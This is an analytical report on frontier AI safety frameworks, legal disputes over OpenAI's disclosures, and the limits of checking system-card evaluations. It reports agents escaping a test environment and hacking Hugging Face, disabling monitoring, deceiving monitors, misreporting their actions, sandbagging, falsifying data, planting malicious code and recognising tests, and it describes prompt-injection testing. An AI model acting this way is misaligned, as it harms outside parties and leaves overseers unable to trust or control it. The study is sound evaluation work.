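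Google may still have kept its promise, because the wording requires evaluations and the company says it did some. Publishing the results, with dates and the version tested, would have settled most of the dispute, but readers have only a spokesperson's assurance that they exist.

### Why some developers keep two frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its legal framework in California and its public summary under the European code. It continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks.

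Anthropic's reason was that a voluntary policy can describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI similarly said that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws, and that it applies whether or not a model used enough computing power in training for the laws to cover it. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained "the foundation" for how it managed the most serious risks.

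Companies have reasonable grounds for having two documents. Legislators in California and Europe use different definitions, and a company that could be fined for missing any goal it published would probably publish less ambitious goals. But with two documents, a company may get public credit for its detailed promises while facing penalties only for breaking the vaguer ones.

Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance document as significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and argued that the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning their safety practices. But Anthropic's best-known commitment, to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, was in the voluntary policy, and the company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

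SB 53 partly covers the voluntary documents, because it bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. But the second document gives OpenAI a new defence against claims that it broke its duty to follow a framework. The Midas Project based its February accusation on the Preparedness Framework. If the same dispute arose now, OpenAI could reply that this isn't the framework it must legally follow. The state might answer that OpenAI says the two documents "together" describe its practices, and that the legal one refers readers to the other for details of how the company governs releases.

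Anyone who scores a promise should therefore record which document contains it. An auditor who checks only the compliance document could truthfully report that a company kept its promises in a year when it broke several voluntary ones.

### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The accusation concerned OpenAI's new legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that none of their system cards gave the risk tiers described in the framework.

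The framework covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. Forlini describes OpenAI's promise as stricter than it is in the text.

| Promise as Forlini describes it | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Each new model gets a tier from one to three for each danger | OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and harmful manipulation has no numbered tiers |
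| Each tier comes with its own safeguards | OpenAI tailors safeguards to a model's capability, but lists none for particular tiers |
| OpenAI will publish its risk assessments | OpenAI records the results in a model report, which it equates with California's transparency report, and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere |

OpenAI therefore didn't clearly promise to publish a tier number for every danger. For cyberattacks, the number would add little, because the framework's second tier closely matches the definition of High in the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI did publish its assessments. Forlini reports that the company rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. That is OpenAI's highest level and corresponds roughly to the third tier.

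The complaint about loss of control is much stronger. OpenAI lists loss of control among the dangers whose severity and probability it currently estimates, and promises to publish details of its assessments. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that danger, so readers can't convert a rating in one document into a rating in the other.

OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. This comparison is useful, but it can't replace an overall judgment about loss of control, because the tiers for that risk concern what a model is able to do, such as reliably evading detection. A model could misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be better at hiding it.

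OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was its foundation and that the newer document described how its practices fitted the regulations. OpenAI thus explained why it has two documents, but not where it published a loss-of-control assessment. If a court found violations and counted one for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. OpenAI had many results to report, and its written commitment helped outsiders notice the one that seemed to be missing.

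### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The lawsuit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

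Neither claim arises directly under SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But press accounts of the case focus on OpenAI's safety assurances and security, not its frameworks.

Those accounts describe the disputed assurances only as general statements about the safety of OpenAI's development and testing. The Associated Press reports that Bonta called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. In the complaint, Bonta contrasts those promises with models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks", deceive monitors and attack outsiders' systems.

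Vague wording may protect OpenAI less under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. To prove that a statement was fraudulent, the state generally has to show that it was likely to deceive the public, but doesn't have to identify a precise promise that the company broke. OpenAI could still argue that broad statements about taking safety seriously are too general to mislead anyone.

OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state says that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. International Business Times UK cautions that these company-reported cases do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

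Another part of the complaint resembles the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In February, OpenAI had conceded that its monitoring wasn't adequate to stop a model from subverting other safeguards. The later incidents make OpenAI's narrow reading of the framework look less prudent, though the safeguards it considered unnecessary in February might not have prevented them.

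OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the Hugging Face incident. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had already called the incident a "warning shot" and promised to invest more in stopping misaligned behaviour. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. These findings support OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, but they don't address the allegation that it misled people.

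The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for every person who received a misleading assurance, and a million people had, the penalties would total $5 billion. Both counts are hypothetical, but they show how much more this law could cost a developer than SB 53.

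The lawsuit could also make other developers more reluctant to publish bad results, since OpenAI's disclosures now help the state's case. But the state is suing partly over what it says OpenAI failed to disclose, and a company that published nothing could look worse to a judge. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

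In some tests, the model didn't accurately report its actions. It could also proceed without asking permission and turn to outside tools even when doing so might be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing tasks that earlier models might have left incomplete. The cancelled model might therefore have looked like an improvement on a benchmark that rewarded only finished tasks. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

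OpenAI cited no published threshold when it cancelled Astra 6.1. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but the company's public explanation didn't rely on that rule. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, chief executive Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business, saying OpenAI wasn't shipping the model because it wouldn't have been good for users.

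OpenAI's cancellation of the model is good evidence that a developer can act on a bad result without a specific public promise. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if safety and profit conflicted more. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Those customers might not mind a model that helped a few people make weapons. OpenAI also lost relatively little by canceling, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and hoped to develop later models from the same base.

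The lack of a published threshold also makes the next release harder to judge. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed compared with GPT-6 Astra. If a new model only has to be no worse than the last one, the standard depends on how honest the last one was. A fixed score would avoid that problem if OpenAI published it before testing the next model.

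## How much of a system card an outside reader can check

The argument for crediting only results depends on readers being able to check them, as Grossman's buyers could count the apples in a box. Readers of system cards usually can't, because they see a score but often don't know enough about the test to repeat it or judge what the score means.

### Two audits of published claims

Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, judging each claim on a six-part rubric and using only the information released with it. Outsiders could directly verify 21% of the claims. They could not directly verify the rest, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or they lacked access to the conditions in which the developer had run the test.

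A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, had a less negative result. Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that puts many models through the same tests. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest were in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

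The gap between 21% and 38.1% probably comes more from the methods than from the developers. A claim can have good support, such as a cited score and a description of the test, even if nobody outside the company can repeat the work. The HELM reports also come from outside testers, who aim to make models comparable.

Chaudhury's sample of 61 claims is small. If it were random, the true figure could be from about 13% to 33%. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8%. Neither range accounts for the choice of rubric, and a stricter or looser one could change either figure a lot.

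Developers' documents look much better when they are scored for completeness. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to judge how fully developers' documentation covered 23 topics, and xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored about 80%. But a developer can write at length about hallucinations without saying how many questions were in the test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same test, the developers supplied none of these details and the outsiders supplied 16.6%. Readers could rarely compare two sources, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test. Where several organisations had reported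 the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

### What a reader needs to know about a score

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a new safety test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. How reassuring this apparent improvement should be depends on several details.

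| Detail | Why it matters for the 0% |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The public may be using a different version from the one tested |
| Prompts, tools and safeguards | OpenAI specifies that Sol had no production safeguards, but the same sentence leaves it unclear whether Astra had them |
| Attempts at each task | A model that oversteps once in ten tries will usually look harmless if it gets only one |
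| Scoring rule | "Beyond the target" could cover any unauthorised connection, or only a successful break-in |
| Human baseline | Careful engineers might also overstep on some of these tasks |
| Uncertainty | After 20 trials with no overstepping, the true rate could still be about 14%; after 300, about 1% |
| Every run made | 0% could be the best of several runs |

Another Astra score shows the effect of withholding even one of these details from readers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, changed it to 2% the same afternoon, and later changed it back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

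Chance could explain the change if the test had few questions. With 200 questions, the margin of error around 4.2% is nearly 3 percentage points. With 5,000, it is about half a point, and chance would almost certainly not explain the change. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of questions.

Anthropic was more open about correcting its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two days after publication, it added a dated list of corrections, so readers who had relied on the first version could see what was different. One correction changed the reported effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on a business simulation.

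### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned this kind of checklist into a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, though some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly. Information only counts if it is in the report itself, even if the test's creators have published it elsewhere.

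The standard applies to sets of test questions and tasks, and doesn't fully cover trials with human novices or attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also measures only how well a developer reports a test, not whether the test is sound or measures danger, so a thorough description of a bad test could earn full marks.

A reader can apply the criteria to a short passage in the summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic concludes there that the model would give only "limited" help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, and acknowledges some uncertainty.

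| STREAM group | Present in the conclusion | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat (3 criteria) | The kind of weapon and the kind of person | A score that would rule the danger in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Nothing | Number of questions, answer format, and who or what graded them |
| Elicitation (3) | The model's name | The exact version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts and tools |
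| Performance (3) | Nothing | Scores, uncertainty and number of runs |
| Baseline (5) | Nothing | Human scores, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation (5) | A conclusion and some uncertainty | What evidence would overturn it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

This shows what a reader would have to find in later chapters before treating "limited" as more than Anthropic's judgment. It isn't a score for the whole card, because a developer can earn credit for details given in those chapters.

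In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped develop the STREAM standard, applied it to the whole reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were more detailed than most. All three came out before STREAM did. For each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

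Much of this would be easy to fix, since 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted had already been met, fully or partly, by at least one company. No company met the other seven. None gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what evidence would change its conclusion.

One of their examples shows how a missing explanation can mislead. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models must find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's creator, SecureBio, later ran both models on a harder version that required picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the o3 report. But a reader of that report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better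 at virology than o1, when the easier test may have been unable to show the difference.

### Turning claims into tests

Outsiders can sometimes check a claim directly on the released model, without the developer's test. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, October 2026) tried this with the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It found 56 claims about self-harm and mental health, violent or harmful content, and bias. Of these, 29 could be tested by prompting the models (20 of Anthropic's 31 claims and 9 of OpenAI's 25). Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders couldn't repeat.

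They then chose 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, as prompts. Only 17 of the 29 claims had a prompt that tested them, because a prompt can be on the same subject as a claim without testing it. For 9 of those 17, complying with a harmful request would contradict the claim.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The researchers then used their software to reword the requests, for example by substituting synonyms, paraphrasing, or naming a different ethnic group, and sent 1,836 variants to each model. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to comply with a variant after refusing the original.

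Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures flagged by the automated graders. In about half of the flagged cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in many others the model hadn't really complied. A watchdog that trusted the automated graders would have reported about sixteen times as many failures as people could confirm, so outsiders' results need checking too.

The 19 confirmed failures contradicted 6 of the 9 claims, but they came from more than 3,600 replies. A single failure disproves a claim that the model never fails, but not a claim that it rarely does. Some of the matches between claims and prompts are also debatable. Anthropic wrote that, on a question-answering test for bias, Opus 4.8's habit of declining to answer "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The counterexample was a reworded request for ethnic slurs, which the model answered. That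 reply was bad, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves on the test Anthropic was describing. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which claims a refusal test could contradict.

Moshood and colleagues report observing no counterexample to the other three claims, which is more careful than calling those claims true. The method is still useful because anyone with ordinary access can use it, and developers could make it more useful by writing claims about behaviour that outsiders can observe.

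### One model, two scores

A reader can know a score is accurate and still misunderstand it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal itself. It measures capability, not safety, but the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's score is equally relevant to tests of dangerous abilities.

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features and 62.7% with the standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. OpenAI's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long games. The harness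 affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% using OpenAI's features, well above its best score with the standard harness.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for the second harness. It explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest parts of long games. Changing those two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same settings in its products, so the higher score is a better guide to what customers will get, but the standard harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled.

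Many reports compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own coverage. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI also seems to have reported its score from the best of several settings. It gave journalists a draft with a score of 98.6%, which matches Astra's result at maximum effort in the second harness. The final score of 99.9% matches the result at high effort, the best of the six effort levels ARC Prize tried. OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that it reports the maximum score at any effort level, so readers who found that note could take this into account.

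If the ability were dangerous, the developer would instead have an incentive to report the lower score. Suppose the games had measured skill at planning cyberattacks, and OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 80%. Astra would have scored well below the threshold with the standard harness and far above it with OpenAI's own features. A company could truthfully publish the 62.7% and avoid the safeguards, and readers could object only if they knew about the harness.

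### Reasons for withholding details

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) observes that companies usually justify limits on outside access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Biological tests add another reason for secrecy, because a detailed question and a good answer could help somebody make a weapon. Published questions can also end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score well without having the ability being tested. To keep developers from training their models for particular tasks, SecureBio gives them only overall scores, so a developer may not know which questions its model got wrong.

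These are good reasons to withhold the questions, but not the number of questions, the number of runs or the margin of error, which wouldn't help a terrorist and would be of little use to a competitor. Trade secrecy is a stronger argument for withholding prompting methods and tools, which can be commercially valuable. Even the questions don't have to be completely secret. *Issue Brief*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends publishing one example from each set, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed.

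For details that really are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the system card. The developer then loses no points for leaving the details out. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar middle tier for conference papers. Confidential reviewers would see everything, while the public would get a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for each redaction, and a statement of what the reviewers examined.

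Current practice falls short of this even when a company cooperates. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute was one of two outside bodies to evaluate the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders couldn't reproduce its safety claims.

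A trusted checker would help most by re-running some of the tests, as auditors with privileged access could. If the checker only confirms that it has received the missing details, readers will know that the description is complete but not whether the score is right.

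## What a developer's own tests can show about danger

Suppose a developer reports, fully and accurately, that its agent did nothing unauthorised in 300 attempts at difficult tasks. Readers still wouldn't know whether the agent is safe. They would also need to know that the testers brought out the model's real abilities, that the model didn't behave better because it recognised a test, that the tasks resemble the situations in which harm would occur, and that 300 attempts were enough.

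### Elicitation

A model can fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor prompts, too few tools or too little time. Elicitation is the work of ruling out the second cause. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capabilities, argues that a claim that doesn't report how the model was elicited describes only the configuration tested. It cites Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, which observed that models often fail a task without tools and then succeed with better support.

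A model that refuses questions can score below a danger threshold even if it knows the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, which comes from the experts' most common answers. But it refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers to another 16, and counting those as correct raises the score to 90.00%. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its own scores, and its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Publishing only the 63.33% would accurately report how the model responded but badly understate what it knows. OpenAI published both of its figures and treats Astra as having High biological capability.

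When testing for more dangerous abilities, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals. This version did slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42), but worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein (0.35 against 0.40). Removing refusals therefore doesn't guarantee the best score. OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because further training, longer runs or different software could bring out greater abilities.

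Testers also limit how much computing a model may use. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks. AISI said that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate its usual measure of ability. The cap makes models easier to compare, but an attacker with money can use more tokens.

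Outside testers also have trouble eliciting a model's full abilities. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, tested Claude Fable 5, the score partly reflected the older Claude Opus 4.8, because about 8% of tasks fell back to that model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

A reasonable standard is that testers try as hard as a likely attacker would. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer's framework only half marks on this point because the developer listed methods such as fine-tuning (extra training on particular tasks) but didn't show that its efforts would match an attacker's.

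Better prompts may not help if a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to keep its capabilities from being removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each model a transcript and asked up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

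They then measured how well these scores separated the two groups using AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or act differently because of it. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's own traffic. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations, when ideally it would explain none.

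Developers and outside testers also record how often models show unprompted awareness of being tested. The table combines figures from OpenAI's card, Li and colleagues' summary of earlier work, and *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. Rates from different tests aren't comparable.

| Model | Setting | How often it showed awareness |
|---|---|---|
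| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs, in its reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over the course of training | Rose from 20% to 80%, in its reasoning |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | About 29% of transcripts, in its internal activity |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high effort | 27.7% of samples, in its reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and effort | 41.1% (50.6% at maximum effort) |
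| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | 2.8% of tasks, in its reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same simulation | 9.6% |

A model can be aware far more often than its writing shows. In hugobowne's figures for Mythos Preview, internal activity clearly suggested awareness in 6.8% of conversational turns, but the model mentioned it in only 0.3%. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put its awareness into words.

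There is mixed evidence that awareness of being tested changes how models behave. Anthropic found "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5, although the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier ones. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to awareness.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the intended targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%), for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the rules more clearly forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of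 500 (0.4%). Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how far that influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that the setting was simulated, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of danger.

Some testers have discounted reassuring results for this reason. Anthropic didn't report full results from three tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could attempt blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic said the model had clearly recognised all three scenarios as tests, and it didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra weren't substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, partly because the model was aware of being tested and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming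 harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### What a task stands for

Some proxy tasks differ greatly from the dangerous work they stand for. OpenAI's coronavirus test uses existing viral proteins with no new mutations, and another of its tests concerns viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI acknowledges that neither is as directly relevant to a threat as designing a human pathogen. Astra's low scores are reassuring only if a model that could help design such a pathogen would have to do well on these tasks. The thresholds are also uncertain, since OpenAI based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and describes them as preliminary.

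A task can also measure something its designers didn't intend. In a test that OpenAI is now retiring, a model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell models that each set contained exactly one that would bind, but some unfinished versions worked it out from a variable name that included "single_true". The final Astra model scored 0.0%, whereas picking one protein at random from each set would be right 20% of the time, so Astra's score probably reflects how it answered as well as what it knew about proteins.

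The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether biological and chemical tests underestimate or overestimate risk. One reason is that they usually examine a single AI tool, while in practice someone might combine several. Tests of ability also measure only part of the risk from a model acting on its own, because a model that can do something harmful may never do it.

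Critics can also read too much into gaps in testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that these gaps create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

### No failures in 300 trials

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. If a model fails at a true rate of p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

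p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass every trial in about one of every 20 tests of 300 trials each. If people used it a million times under the same conditions, it would fail about 10,000 times. When a model passes every trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
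|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. It also assumes that the developer reported every run, not just the best ones, and that the trials were independent. If the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios attempted ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the developer has only 30 independent trials and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%.

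Running more trials doesn't help if the model is then used under different conditions from those tested. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 1,700 per million. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Apollo saw no false labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 150 per million. But that limit applies only to prompts with the explanation, and many users wouldn't think to include one.

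OpenAI's largest test of this kind simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. That is about 630 flags per million tasks, with a 95% range of roughly 430 to 880. OpenAI calls the overall prevalence very low, which is fair for any single task, but a company that ran a million similar tasks should expect hundreds of flags. The range doesn't account for the possibility that the monitor missed bad behaviour or flagged innocent actions.

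### Why real use may be worse

The arithmetic holds only if real use resembles the test, but attackers look for the prompts most likely to make a model fail and can keep trying. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tested Astra with repeated attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

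Ordinary users can also expose problems by giving a model tools, permissions or long projects that the testers didn't try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover a system's unexpected abilities and tendencies only after it is in use. Brundage and colleagues write that public reports rarely contain enough detail to show whether a test's conclusions hold in other conditions.

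Real use can be safer than a developer's tests suggest, because developers often choose unusually hard cases and switch safeguards off. In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, 18.8% of the time without instructions on when to ask for approval. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rate was 8.0%. A developer that tests only without safeguards may overstate the danger to its customers, but it learns more about what happens if a safeguard fails.

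### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also improve without much work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this problem, examines whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

They began with 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and adjusted the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which models differ most. Each model's capability score was its total under those weights:

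capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's adjusted score on a test and w is that test's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models in the study. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

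| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
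| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

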